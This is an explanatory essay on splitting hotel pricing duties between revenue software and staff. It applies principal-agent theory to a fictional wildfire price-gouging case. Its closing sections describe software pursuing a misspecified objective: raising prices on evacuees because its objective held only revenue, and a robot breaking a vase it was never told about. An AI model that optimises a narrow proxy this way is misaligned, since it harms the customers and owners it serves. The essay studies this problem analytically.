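# Dividing pricing duties between software and people: which duties to separate, and what to do when they meet in one price

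## The duties involved in setting a price

Revenue management is the practice of steering demand, mostly by changing prices and by opening or closing cheaper offers, so that a firm with limited supply earns more from it. Airlines developed it, hotels took it up in the 1980s, and car-rental firms, restaurants and cruise lines followed. Pricing software now does much of this work. It forecasts demand and then sets prices, or recommends them to a manager, to maximize a single number, usually revenue. Strauss and Frische (2023) explain in *Operational Research* that revenue is the usual target because a hotel cannot add rooms at short notice, most of its costs are fixed, and one more guest costs it little, so the price that brings in the most revenue is also roughly the most profitable.

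A price can also leave a guest feeling cheated or put the hotel in breach of the law. Someone has to guard against those results too, and in many firms a person does this while software manages revenue.

### One price from forecast to lawsuit

Suppose a 50-room hotel near Los Angeles is setting the price of a standard double room for the night of Saturday, January 11, 2025. The hotel and its figures are fictional, but wildfires did break out in the area on the Tuesday of that week. On an ordinary Saturday in January, the hotel sells 30 rooms at $200 each.

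Well before that night, the software forecasts how many people will want the room. Koupriouchina (2019), in *Judgmental adjustments in revenue management*, describes this forecast as the starting point for everything else the system calculates, and cites an estimate that a 20% cut in forecast error could add 1% to the revenue the system generates. The duty at this stage is to forecast accurately. Software does most of the forecasting, but a revenue manager (the employee who runs the system) can change the forecast before it is used to set prices. For instance, she may know that a conference has moved to another city, which past bookings don't show. Koupriouchina gathered 228,649 such changes from 1,752 hotels. It is less clear whether these changes help, and the earlier studies she reviews disagree.

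The next duty is choosing the price. *Strategic Responses to Algorithmic Recommendations* (Garcia, Tolvanen and Wagner, 2023) uses records from nine fairly small, family-run hotels that buy price recommendations from an outside firm. The firm's software uses the bookings so far, the weather, public holidays, local events, the hotel's reputation and competitors' prices to recommend one price for each room on each arrival date. When the manager logs in, she sees the recommended price beside the current one and can accept it with one click. To override it, she has to open another screen and type in her own price.

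The manager formally holds the duty to earn revenue, but in practice the software performs much of it. Managers changed a given price about once every 35 days, while the recommendation changed about once every seven. When managers changed a price, they copied the recommendation exactly about two-thirds of the time in the full data, and 84% of the time in the subset that Garcia and colleagues mainly analyse, where the previous price had matched the recommendation. Large chains automate more of the process. INFORMS's *2011 Edelman Finalist InterContinental Hotels* describes a pricing module that was running in 2,077 hotels and calculated room rates from occupancy, competitors' prices and the sensitivity of demand to price. The system in *Carlson Rezidor Hotel Group Maximizes Revenue Through Improved Demand Management* used much the same inputs plus a set of business rules. Such a rule, for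 example a ceiling on the rate, can serve a purpose unrelated to revenue.

On January 7 the fires start, and families who have left their homes look for rooms. The software detects a burst of bookings and raises its recommended price for Saturday from $200 to $260, and the manager clicks to accept it.

Publishing the price is a separate duty, which involves making sure that the displayed price is correct and lawful on every site. In the hotels that Garcia and colleagues studied, the manager's figure was an index, and each sales channel might add a surcharge or take off a discount before a customer saw it. Reservations staff usually handle publication, though outside platforms can take on part of it. According to the Santa Monica Daily Press, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, praised Airbnb after the fires for blocking increases above 10% in affected areas.

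By Sunday morning, the hotel can measure how the night's sales went. The usual measure is revenue per available room, which Johnson & Wales University's *Essential Revenue Management Strategies for Hotel Professionals* defines as total room revenue divided by the number of rooms the hotel had to sell. On the ordinary Saturday, the hotel sells 30 of its 50 rooms at $200, which works out to $120 per available room. This Saturday it sold all 50 at $260, so the figure rose to $260. Anyone looking only at this measure would call the night excellent.

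A guest may or may not then complain. One remembers paying $200 in the autumn and says so at the front desk, another writes a bad review, and a third says nothing and never returns, leaving the hotel with no record of why. Front-desk staff and the general manager usually hold the duty of fair treatment, but they hear about only some of the failures. Investigators have the same problem. One who looked into hotel prices after a 2015 California fire told ABC7 News that he asked guests what they had paid before he went to the front desk, and that the answer was often twice the usual rate. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Opens Price Gouging Investigations* reports that state agents were again following up leads from complaints ten years later.

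The last duty is handling legal challenges to the price. During a declared emergency, California's Penal Code generally forbids a seller to charge more than 10% above its earlier price, which for the fictional hotel means a ceiling of $220. If the manager had kept to $220 and still filled the hotel, it would have taken in $2,000 less that night, and the yardstick would have counted her compliance with the law as a loss. In a large chain, lawyers hold this duty. In a family-run hotel, probably nobody does until a letter arrives. After the fires, the California Department of Justice sent more than 700 letters to hotels and landlords accused of price gouging.

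These cases move slowly. In July 2026, eighteen months after the fires, Los Angeles County (2026) published an account of a lawsuit alleging that the Langham hotel in Pasadena had charged guests more than 10% above the rates it advertised just before the emergency. In a larger case, the city of Los Angeles is suing Airbnb, which Bonta had praised. ABC7's *LA sues Airbnb for price gouging during January wildfires, report says* (2025) reports the city's allegation that Airbnb set prices with its Smart Pricing tool, which adjusts them to demand. A court has since refused to dismiss the case, which concerns at least 2,600 properties, according to the Los Angeles City Attorney's *City Attorney Hydee Feldstein Soto’s Lawsuit Against Airbnb over Wildfire-Related Price Gouging* (2026). The court has not yet decided whether the allegations are true. Bonta had warned businesses that they could not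 blame the tool: "Algorithm or not, you're still responsible for price gouging on your platforms."

A shop's price goes through the same steps, but the legal risks at the end are often different. In an overview on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, a law firm warns retailers about antitrust suits against competitors who use the same pricing software, and about growing scrutiny of prices tailored to an individual customer's browsing history or location.

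### Principals, agents and the teacher paid by test scores

Economists call a person or firm that delegates work and bears its results a principal, and whoever does the work an agent. In the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular account of the research that won Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmstrom that year's economics prize, the principal is an employer and the agent is an employee. The hotel's owner is a principal in this sense, and her revenue manager is an agent. The pricing software is also an agent, if the term is stretched somewhat.

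When a principal delegates work, the agent's goals may differ from hers, and she cannot see everything the agent does. So she rewards something she can see, with a bonus or a raise if the agent is an employee. For software, the nearest equivalent to the reward is the objective, the quantity its designers build it to maximize. For the hotel's software, the objective might be revenue per available room.

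The difficulty starts when a job has several parts and only some of them are measured. This is the multitask problem, which Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) introduce in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* with a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder. Critics expect them to spend more of their limited time on drill, which now earns them money, and less on curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing, which do not. A teacher may do this without being lazy or cynical, and even while working harder than before. Holmstrom and Milgrom find the same pattern in a factory that pays by the piece, where output goes up while quality, or the care of the machines, goes down.

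In extreme cases, the same incentives can lead to outright cheating. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who in 1989 gave her pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own rating. Baskin's *In Nobel Prize lecture, lessons for managing employee incentives* reports that Holmstrom gave another example in his lecture, the bank Wells Fargo, where staff earned bonuses for the number of accounts they opened and invented accounts to get them.

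There is decent experimental evidence for the milder version. In *Subjective versus Objective Incentives and Employee Productivity*, Brown and Andrabi (2022) randomly assigned 234 private schools in Pakistan to three pay schemes. One gave every teacher a 5% raise. The other two gave raises of 0 to 10%, one based on the manager's rating of the teacher and the other on pupils' test results. Both kinds of performance pay raised scores by a modest 0.09 of a standard deviation. But under test-based pay, teachers spent five times as much class time on test preparation and shouted more, and pupils reported less love of learning. None of this happened under manager-rated pay. In Kenya, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer found in *Teacher Incentives* that rewards for exam results raised scores on the exams that counted towards the reward but not on unrelated ones.

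The managers in the Pakistani study came close to rewarding what nobody could measure, by using their own judgment. Not all of them did it well. Among the worst fifth of managers, Brown and Andrabi could not rule out that the scheme had no effect. So a person's judgment can stand in for a missing number, provided that the person judges well.

In the example, test scores reflect a measurable duty, one whose results can soon be measured accurately. Encouraging curiosity is a hard-to-measure duty because its results are noisy, late or unrecorded. In pricing, revenue per night is measurable. Fair treatment, customer relations and legal judgment are mostly hard to measure.

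A principal who faces both kinds of task can weaken the reward, in the extreme by paying a flat salary, so that the agent has no reason to favour the part that gets measured. Or she can split the job. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* extends the school example by giving teacher A bonuses for mathematics scores and no other duties, while teacher B draws a salary for the rest. Splitting the job is separation of duties, and Holmstrom and Milgrom derive it formally, with one job for the tasks that are easiest to measure and another for the remainder.

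### Why revenue went to software first

American Airlines began researching how to manage its seat revenue in the early 1960s, according to *Yield Management at American Airlines* (Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, 1992). The problem was too large to solve at once, so the airline's analysts split it into three smaller ones and combined the answers: how far to overbook, how many seats to sell at a discount, and which passengers' routes to favour. The airline estimated the benefit at $1.4 billion over three years. In the mid-1980s, Marriott built a system for its hotels that produced daily forecasts and recommendations across 160,000 rooms. Koupriouchina repeats an estimate that revenue management brought the company $100 million a year.

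The number of prices explains part of this. The data that Garcia and colleagues used contain nearly 6 million daily price records from nine hotels over about 14 months, or some 1,500 prices per hotel per day. A family running a 50-room hotel won't reconsider that many prices every morning, but software can. It also has many results to learn from, because the same hotels took about 60,000 bookings in that time, or roughly 16 a day each.

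A firm can also measure the results in money, so it can test the software and trust what it finds. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports a trial at China Lodging Group, a hotel company, in which revenue per available room rose by 11.8%, a difference that chance alone would produce less than 1% of the time. The figures also show that one hotel got most of its increase by filling more rooms, and another by charging more for them.

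Nothing like this exists for fairness or law. At 16 bookings a day, a hotel would record more than 8,000 sales in the eighteen months between the fires and the county's account of the Langham lawsuit. The lawsuit is a single result, and it came too late to correct the rates in question. A hotel that charged just as much but drew no complaint would have had no result.

### One price, two duties

So it looks sensible that many firms give software the duty with fast, plentiful results and give people the others. This arrangement resembles that of teacher A and teacher B.

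Pricing may not resemble Holmstrom and Milgrom's school example closely enough for the same division to work. In their example, different teachers can teach basic skills and higher-level thinking at different times of the day, provided the two kinds of teaching can be separated. What teacher B does in her hour then does not affect teacher A's lesson. A hotel room on a given night, however, has one price, which affects both duties. The same $260 produced the excellent night, drew the guest's complaint and broke the law. The manager responsible for fairness cannot correct it without changing the figure that the software's objective depends on. Lowering it to $220 reduces revenue, while keeping it at $260 leaves her own duty undone, however conscientiously she answers complaints afterwards.

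We call this interaction through the price, because one price changes the results of both duties. People also have other tools, such as an apology, a refund or a free night, but these work only after the sale and only for customers who complained. Suppose software is responsible for revenue, and people are responsible for fairness, customers and law. Under these conditions, it is an open question whether each duty will be done well or whether the side responsible for revenue will end up setting the price for everyone.

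## Why agency theory groups duties by how well they can be measured

The argument for splitting a job starts with the problems that arise when one person does all of it. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a contractor remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, his attention to detail or the quality of his advice, and without some of these the job is worth nothing to her. A bonus for finishing early would lead him to put all his effort into speed, much as rewards for test scores push a teacher towards drill. Under a flat fee he will divide his time as she asks, and their first proposition is that this is the best contract in this case, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

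The flat fee works only under Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that people will do some work without a bonus, up to the point where it stops being agreeable. To get more work, the owner has to reward something she can measure, and then the care disappears. If she has two workers, she can give one strong incentives and the other weak ones, but she then has to decide which duties each should hold.

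### What a bonus costs

Holmstrom and Milgrom imagine two identical workers and a large number of small duties. The principal has already decided how much attention each duty should get and wants to obtain it as cheaply as possible. A worker's private cost, C(t), depends only on his total attention, t, and rises at an increasing rate. The principal sees a measured result for each duty, which in the simplest case is the attention spent on it plus a random error with variance σ². She pays a fixed salary plus α times the measured result, so α is the incentive strength.

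Because of the error, some of the worker's pay is luck. The variance of his pay from one duty is α²σ², and a worker who dislikes risk will want a higher salary to put up with it. The extra comes to (r/2)α²σ², where r expresses how much he dislikes risk. If the principal doubles the incentive strength, this risk cost quadruples. Her total cost is both workers' effort costs plus the risk costs of all the duties:

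C(t₁) + C(t₂) + (r/2) × (the sum of α²σ² over all duties)

She can't simply set α low, because the worker would stop early. He works until one more unit of attention costs him as much as it earns, so α has to equal C′(t), the cost of that last unit. It also has to be the same for every duty he holds, because a unit of attention costs him the same wherever he spends it, and he would drop the other duties for one that paid better. So a busier worker needs stronger incentives on all his duties, including the noisiest. Most of what follows comes from this link.

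The assumptions that pay follows a straight line and that workers dislike risk may look arbitrary, since neither always holds. Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in 1987 that straight-line pay is the best contract when a worker can watch his results build up and adjust as he goes. They think this fits pay over a month, a quarter or perhaps a year. As for risk, they note that a model with no randomness, in which the worker can waste resources manipulating his figures, can produce the same incentive strengths.

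### One duty, one holder

Suppose the owner of the fictional hotel must divide eight duties between two employees, and each duty needs 0.5 units of attention. The four measurable duties, with an error variance of 1, are revenue, occupancy, forecast accuracy and the speed of replies to booking requests. The four that are hard to measure, with a variance of 9, are fair treatment, the goodwill of regular guests, legal judgment and the hotel's standing in the town. Let C(t) = t²/2, so C′(t) = t, and let r/2 = 1. The example treats the duties as separable, which is doubtful when several of them depend on one price.

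If the two employees share all eight duties equally, each has a workload of 2, an effort cost of 2, and needs an incentive strength of 2 on every duty. The variances add up to 40, so each employee's risk cost is 2² × 40, or 160. The total cost of effort and risk for both employees is 324.

Now the owner gives each employee four whole duties. Their workloads are still 2, so the same incentive strength produces the same work. But the error in each measured result affects one person's pay instead of two people's. The risk cost falls from 320 to 160, and the total from 324 to 164.

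Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 5 states that two workers should never be jointly responsible for a duty. Their proof takes any set of shared duties and reassigns each one entirely to one worker, keeping each worker's total attention the same. Both workers still have the same incentive to work, but half the bonuses on those duties are gone, along with the risk they carried. Making one person answerable for each duty is an old principle of management, but Holmstrom and Milgrom believed they were the first to derive it formally from incentives.

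### Noisy duties with noisy duties

As long as the workloads are equal, the cost doesn't depend on who gets which duties, so separating them by measurability saves nothing by itself. The owner can give all four measurable duties to one employee and all four hard-to-measure ones to the other, or give each employee two of each kind, and the cost is 164 either way. Both employees have an incentive strength of 2, so the same total variance is multiplied by the same number.

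The grouping starts to matter when the workloads differ. Suppose one employee has three duties and a workload of 1.5, while the other has five duties and a workload of 2.5. The squared workloads are 2.25 and 6.25, so putting a duty in the smaller job lowers its risk cost by 4 per unit of variance. This saves 4 for a measurable duty and 36 for a hard-to-measure one. The smaller job has room for only three duties, so the owner should fill it with hard-to-measure ones.

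| Division of the eight duties | Workloads | Effort cost | Risk cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both employees share every duty | 2 and 2 | 4 | 320 | 324 |
| Four each, in any grouping | 2 and 2 | 4 | 160 | 164 |
| Three hard duties to one, the rest to the other | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4.25 | 142 | 146.25 |
| Three measurable duties to one, the rest to the other | 1.5 and 2.5 | 4.25 | 238 | 242.25 |
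| Two hard duties to one, the rest to the other | 1 and 3 | 5 | 216 | 221 |

In the general version, Proposition 6, if one worker devotes less total attention to the job than the other, that worker should get every duty that is harder to measure than a single cut-off, and the other worker should get the rest.

Holmstrom and Milgrom define how hard a duty is to measure by its "information coefficient". This is the error variance divided by the square of how much the measured result responds to a little more attention, then divided by the attention the duty needs. In the example it is 18 for each hard duty and 2 for each measurable one. The second division is there because the principal is rationing the attention of the worker with weak incentives and wants each unit of it to save as much risk as possible. A noisy duty that takes all day can therefore count as easier to measure than a slightly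 less noisy one that takes five minutes.

The proof compares what it would cost the principal to assign a duty to each worker. A unit of a worker's attention costs what it would be worth on his other duties, plus the risk cost of rewarding it. The worker with the smaller job has scarcer attention, but his risk cost is lower because his incentives are weaker. That lower risk cost matters most for duties that are hard to measure, so those go to him. The cut-off between the two jobs falls where assigning a duty to either worker would cost the same.

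### Unequal jobs for identical people

So far the unequal workloads have been an assumption. Under Proposition 7, the principal should choose unequal workloads if the duties differ at all in how well she can measure them. Even though the two workers are identical, one should get the hard-to-measure duties, a lighter workload and weaker incentives.

The proof starts with two jobs of equal workload, one containing the hard-to-measure duties and the other the measurable ones, and moves a little work from the first to the second. The total burden of effort barely changes, since at equal workloads one worker's burden falls by about as much as the other's rises. But the principal can now weaken incentives in the first job, where measurement is noisy, and has to strengthen them only in the second, where there is little noise.

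The same thing happens in the example when the owner moves one whole hard duty. The risk cost of the three hard duties that stay falls by 47.25. The four measurable duties cost 9 more, the duty that moved costs 20.25 more, and effort costs 0.25 more. She saves 17.75, or about 11% of 164. If she also moves a second hard duty, the total rises to 221, so she does best with three hard duties in the small job.

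In this best division, the employee with strong incentives still holds one hard-to-measure duty. The split depends on the workloads and need not follow the natural boundary between revenue and fairness. The arrangement works because even the hard-to-measure duties in the example have some measure, however noisy, and the owner pays for it at the same rate as for the others. If a duty had no measure, no bonus could reward it, and an employee with strong incentives for other duties would ignore it. Only someone on a flat salary could hold it, and he would do as much as he was willing to do without a bonus. Teacher B is in this position, drawing a salary for everything except mathematics scores.

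### What the model leaves out

Holmstrom and Milgrom write that their model "caricatures the problem of how jobs are constructed", because it lets the principal group duties however she likes, which she often can't do in practice. A factory worker paid by the piece decides at every moment whether to go faster or be more careful. His employer can write "quality" into somebody else's job description, but the worker still controls how carefully he works. Holmstrom and Milgrom also say that maintaining quality and producing output cannot always be separated. This is the most important caveat for pricing, since the duties involved in setting a single room rate may be inseparable too.

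The size of the duties matters too. The principal can always shift a little work from one job to the other when there are many tiny duties, but with a few large ones, any shift may make the workloads so unequal that the extra effort cost outweighs the saving in risk. In the hotel example, if the employees hardly mind risk, so that r/2 is 0.01 instead of 1, the equal split costs 5.6 and the unequal split that was better before costs 5.67.

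They also assume that the errors in different measures are unrelated. In a hotel, they are often related, because a good summer for tourism raises both room revenue and restaurant revenue, whatever the staff do. When errors rise and fall together, the owner has a reason to put the two duties in different jobs, even if both are equally easy to measure. She can then compare the two employees and discount the luck they shared, and neither employee's pay depends entirely on the weather. If the errors tend to cancel, she has a reason to keep the duties together.

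Holmstrom and Milgrom's two-worker model also assumes that all duties compete equally, when in fact doing one duty can make another easier. A receptionist who spends time with guests, for example, may find that complaints take less effort to settle. In a separate part of their paper, Holmstrom and Milgrom work out how this affects the reward for a teacher whose pupils' test scores are the only measure. The reward for test scores should be stronger when teaching basic skills makes it easier for her to teach higher-level thinking, because it then encourages both, and weaker when the two compete for her attention. The two-worker model also keeps everyone in the same job for good, so it can't be used to decide whether employees should rotate.

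### Restrictions in place of rewards

An employee with weak incentives loses little by spending the afternoon on her own affairs. Her employer could reward her work more strongly, but this is expensive if the work is hard to measure. He could instead forbid the activities that compete with it. Holmstrom and Milgrom treat both as ways to draw her attention to a duty, by making either that duty more rewarding or everything else less so.

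They assume that an employer can ban an activity more easily than ration it. An office can enforce a rule against personal phone calls, but hardly a rule limiting them to 2% of the day. In a made-up example, an hour of an employee's attention is worth $10 to her firm, and t hours on a private sideline are worth 12t − t² dollars to her. She will spend time on the sideline until another hour there is worth no more to her than an hour of the firm's work.

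If the firm pays her $9 for each extra hour's worth of measured results, she spends 1.5 hours on the sideline. That time is worth $15.75 to her and costs the firm $15 of work, so the two together do better if the firm allows the sideline. Now suppose the sideline and the value of her work stay the same, but her results are so noisy that the firm can afford to pay only $4. She then spends four hours on the sideline, gaining $32 while the firm loses $40, so the two together do better if the firm bans it.

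Propositions 3 and 4 generalize this. An employee should have more freedom when her incentives are stronger and face more rules when her work is harder to measure. Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest that the rigid rules of bureaucracies may be a sensible response to work that is hard to measure. The propositions also imply that an employer may be right to ban a more valuable activity and allow a less valuable one, if the more valuable one tempts people to spend too long on it.

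Some evidence fits the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite studies by Anderson and Schmittlein of why makers of electronic components sell through their own employees in some districts and through independent representatives in others. The best predictor of an in-house sales force was how hard it was to measure an individual salesperson's results. Employment may be more attractive in those cases because an employer can forbid staff to sell other firms' products.

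But the same finding fits a different explanation, which Holmstrom and Milgrom set out in Proposition 2. An independent seller, unlike an employee, owns the goodwill he builds with customers, so he has his own reason to look after it, and strong rewards for sales do less damage. The proposition also fits fast-food chains, where franchise holders paid the chain at most 10% of sales and kept the rest, while managers of similar company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives. All this evidence concerns employment and ownership. It supports the general idea that measurement shapes jobs, but it does not test whether grouping duties by measurability works better than mixing them.

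Restrictions matter for pricing because a firm can use them without measuring the second duty. One example is a price limit, a bound set in advance on the prices that software may choose.

### When one number covers several duties

In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, every duty has its own measure. They say this loses no generality because one can always redefine the duties to make it true. Corts (2007) disagrees in *Teams versus individual accountability*, arguing that redefinition works only if the firm has enough independent measures to tell the duties apart, and many firms don't. For example, a hotel's revenue per available room depends on the forecast, the price, and whether guests liked their last stay enough to return.

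Corts gives the example of a firm that sells industrial equipment to two customers. Each customer requires both selling and customer care, but the firm can measure only total sales to each. It can make each of two employees responsible for both tasks for one customer, which Corts calls individual accountability. Or it can assign selling to one employee and customer care to the other, and reward each of them on sales to both customers. Corts calls this a team, though it also separates duties.

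Suppose selling and care are equally valuable to the firm, but care raises the sales figure twice as much per unit of effort. In Corts's model, the ideal effort on each duty is then 1. An employee who does both duties for one customer responds to a single bonus rate. Leaving risk aside, the best rate is 0.6, which leads to an effort of 0.6 on selling and 1.2 on care. In a team, the firm can set a rate of 1 for the seller and 0.5 for the person handling care, so both efforts equal 1. Total value after effort costs rises from 1.8 to 2.

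The disadvantage is that each team member's pay now depends on two noisy numbers instead of one. Corts finds that teams are better when the measure distorts effort badly enough, and individual accountability is better when workers dislike risk enough. Mukherjee and Vasconcelos (2010) argue that when bonuses are informal promises, sharing responsibility still eases the multitask problem but may make the promises less credible. They therefore expect teams mainly in firms that care a lot about their reputation.

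Corts also contradicts Proposition 6 for the case where the sales figure for one customer is very precise and the figure for the other is almost pure noise. Holmstrom and Milgrom's grouping would give both well-measured duties to one employee. Corts finds it better to split them, so that each employee has one well-measured duty and one that the firm can barely measure. An employee with both well-measured duties would be judged on the two by a single sales figure, and would neglect one of them.

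Part of the disagreement is about whether people work without a bonus. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, an employee on a flat salary still does some work, so it is worth giving him the hard-to-measure duties. In Corts's model, nobody does anything without a bonus, so those duties get almost no effort whoever holds them, and the firm may as well group duties to suit the ones it can measure easily. Holmstrom and Milgrom's grouping is therefore much more attractive if the person given a hard-to-measure duty cares about it. A general manager who dislikes seeing guests overcharged is a good person to put in charge of fair treatment, but an indifferent one will do little for it, even if the owner has carefully separated it from revenue.

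A firm faces a related problem when it chooses whether to divide work by product or by function. *A Multi-Task Principal-Agent Approach to Organizational Form* (Besanko, Régibeau and Rockett, 2005) considers a firm with two products and two functions, such as marketing and research. The firm can measure each product's profit, with some error, but not each function's profit. For a hotel company, the products might be two hotels and the functions pricing and guest relations.

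If the products and functions are all alike, Besanko and colleagues find that the firm should have one manager for each product, because that manager's pay needs to depend on only one profit figure. A manager in charge of one function for both products has to be rewarded through both figures, and if the errors in the two figures are unrelated, the risk cost of getting the same effort is exactly twice as high. They conclude that a firm should organize around what it can measure well. This counts against separating pricing from guest relations, because the hotel company's accounts show profit by hotel.

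Two things can change the answer. First, effort on behalf of one product may also help the other, as when a forecasting method developed for one hotel is useful at the next. Such spillovers shrink the advantage of dividing by product, and complete spillovers eliminate it. Second, one function may matter much more than the other. The firm then wants stronger incentives for that function, which it can't provide if each manager does both. Besanko and colleagues show that when the spillovers are large enough, a sufficiently big difference in importance between the functions makes dividing by function better. So a company with many similar hotels, whose profits respond far more to pricing than to guest relations, has a better case for a separate pricing job than a single family-run hotel does.

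### Conflicting duties and substitutes

Itoh (1993), in *Job design, delegation, and cooperation*, found that incentives can be a reason to group duties. Balmaceda (2011), in *Job Design and Incentives*, describes Itoh's 1994 version, which has two duties and only one measure of their joint result. If the duties compete only weakly for attention, one person should do both. A plausible reason is that a single bonus then encourages both kinds of effort, whereas a second employee would have to bear the same risk as the first. If the duties compete strongly, a single employee tends to concentrate on one of them, and the principal does better with two specialists.

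Dewatripont, Jewitt and Tirole (2000) survey several reasons to separate duties besides measurement, including the "missions" that can motivate staff when bonuses don't, and conflicts between duties. Balmaceda takes from the survey the advice not to put conflicting duties in the same job. This seems to apply quite directly to pricing. An employee who earns one bonus for higher room rates and another for fewer complaints about room rates is rewarded partly for undoing her own work. The conflict would exist even if the hotel could measure complaints perfectly.

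Career concerns lead to another grouping, by skill. Some employees work hard mainly to show future employers how able they are. In Balmaceda's summary, these employees should have focused jobs whose duties require similar skills, so that good results are clear evidence of talent. By that standard, a firm might put forecasting and legal judgment in different jobs simply because they require different skills.

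Balmaceda's own model leads to the opposite of Itoh's conclusion. His employees don't mind risk, but the firm has to pay each at least some minimum, so every extra employee is costly. After signing their contracts, employees may learn which duties will raise their measured results most, and they work on those at the expense of the rest. To limit this, the firm can make jobs narrower and give each its own bonus rate. If the minimum payment is low enough, the firm hires a specialist for every duty. Above some threshold, it combines at least some duties.

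Balmaceda finds that the more strongly duties compete for an employee's attention, the less the firm should separate them. When duties are close substitutes, an employee has little preference about how to divide her time, so she chooses between them based on her private information. A broad job then works much like a narrow one, and the firm can save the cost of an extra employee. He also finds that employees with a strong sense of how the work should be done are less inclined to game the measure, which is another reason to trust them with broad jobs.

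The two sides of this disagreement address different problems. Holmstrom and Milgrom's principal knows how much attention each duty should get and worries that a bonus will draw it away. Balmaceda's firm doesn't know where attention will be most useful on a given day, so it wants an employee who can find out and concentrate there. A hotel owner may face Balmaceda's problem when deciding which of several booking sites deserves more effort. With revenue and fair treatment, her problem is closer to Holmstrom and Milgrom's, because she wants some of both every night and doesn't want an employee to concentrate on whichever pays better.

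## What carries over when one jobholder is software

Suppose the owner of the fictional hotel replaces one of her two employees with pricing software. She still has eight duties to assign, four measurable and four hard to measure, and most of her cost is still the extra pay that compensates for risk. If the software takes the measurable duties, the remaining employee has a workload of 2 and needs an incentive strength of 2 on duties whose error variances add up to 36. The effort costs 2 and the risk costs 144, for a total of 146. If the software takes the hard-to-measure duties instead, the error variances of the employee's duties add up to only 4, and the total cost is 18.

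The original reason for grouping duties by measurability disappears when one jobholder is software. Noisy measures are costly because they make a person's pay uncertain, and software draws no pay. Taken literally, the theory therefore implies that the noisiest duties should go to the software, which is the opposite of what firms do, and that the owner would do better still to give it all eight duties. This would be absurd for a hotel, because the example assumes that every duty has a measure that is noisy but right on average, and fair treatment has no such measure.

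### Effort, attention and risk

Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that attention is a burden on the worker, and a heavier one as the day goes on. Software has no such burden. Cheng, Dogan and Yildirim (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Team Dynamics*, assume that an AI system always makes an effort. They quote Foucault and colleagues, who observe that AI doesn't shirk, get sloppy when bored or seek perks, but that its strict pursuit of a programmed objective creates other agency problems.

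Software also doesn't have to take time from one duty to do more of another. The teacher who drilled her students instead of encouraging their curiosity was moving her effort to the work that paid more, but software can calculate another thousand prices without taking time away from guests.

The assumption that the jobholder dislikes risk fits software worst, and it is somewhat doubtful even for people. *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002) describes the standard test, which is whether firms use less incentive pay where results are more uncertain. Studies of executives, sharecroppers and franchises have not confirmed this pattern, and some have found the opposite.

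Incentive strength has no direct counterpart in software either. If software chooses a price to maximize α times revenue, it will choose the same price whether α is 1 or 0.1, because multiplying every result by the same positive number doesn't change which one is largest. A school can pay a teacher a flat salary so that she doesn't neglect the work it can't measure, but setting α to zero leaves the software with no basis for choosing a price. Lowering the weight on revenue makes a difference only if the objective includes another goal to trade off against revenue.

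Noise still matters when the jobholder is software, because software has to learn from results. The average of n independent results, each with variance σ², has an error variance of σ²/n, so software needs nine times as many results to learn equally precisely when σ² is 9 instead of 1. A small hotel has plenty of bookings to learn from but hardly any lawsuits. This is a decent reason to give software the measurable duties, and it doesn't depend on pay.

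Consistency can be a drawback too. Sen and Jakkaraju (2025), in *When Should AI Follow?*, simulate two decision-makers. One gives most weight to recent results, as people tend to, and the other weights all the results in its memory equally, to represent software. The second preserves whatever pattern it inherits, good or bad. It does best when it follows a person who has started well, but after a poor start even random choices beat it. Sen and Jakkaraju stress that real AI systems don't literally update this way. Still, a tired manager who overcharges guests one night may do better the next, whereas software with a faulty objective will overcharge them whenever the same conditions return.

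### Precise measures that miss something

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its risk, meaning the noise in it, and its distortion. Distortion is the mismatch between what raises the measure and what raises the value of the work to the principal.

Suppose the hotel can add $100 to tonight's revenue in two ways. It can answer booking requests faster, which also pleases guests and is worth $120 in the long run. Or it can charge more to guests who have nowhere else to go, which loses $300 in later bookings and leaves the hotel $200 worse off. Tonight's revenue rises by exactly $100 either way, with no noise in the figure, so a thousand more nights of revenue data would not show which method the hotel had used.

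An owner who ties a person's pay to a performance measure has to worry about the risk in that pay and about distortion in the measure. With software the risk no longer matters, but the distortion remains, and she has one fewer defence against it. She could offer a person a weaker bonus on a distorted measure, but a weaker bonus doesn't change the behaviour of software that only maximizes revenue.

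### Gaps that people fill

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare a software objective to a contract. A complete contract would fix the agent's reward for every action in every circumstance. Nobody can write one, because people can't foresee everything, drafting takes time, and courts can't verify some of what matters. For example, an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop. Software designers face much the same difficulties, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield regard faulty objectives as routine and largely unavoidable.

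A designer can choose software's goal, but this makes software easier to direct than an employee only when the stated goal matches what the designer values. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a mismatch between the two as a multitask problem. For example, a designer may think of fetching coffee as one task when it is two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anybody in the break room. They suggest that a self-driving car may need weaker rewards for speed if its rewards for cooperating with other drivers are unreliable. They also warn that the parts of a task may not be modular, in which case nobody can optimize them separately. Setting a room rate may well be such a task.

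People fill many of the gaps in their contracts. Someone hired to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, even if her contract doesn't mention vases. She knows that if she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path.

A revenue manager's contract probably doesn't mention wildfires, but a decent manager understands that she shouldn't charge fleeing families whatever they will pay. The fictional hotel's software had no term for this in its objective, so it treated the burst of bookings on January 7 as ordinary demand. Yet the manager accepted the $260 price with one click. Her understanding of this unwritten duty protects guests only if she stops to think about the price.

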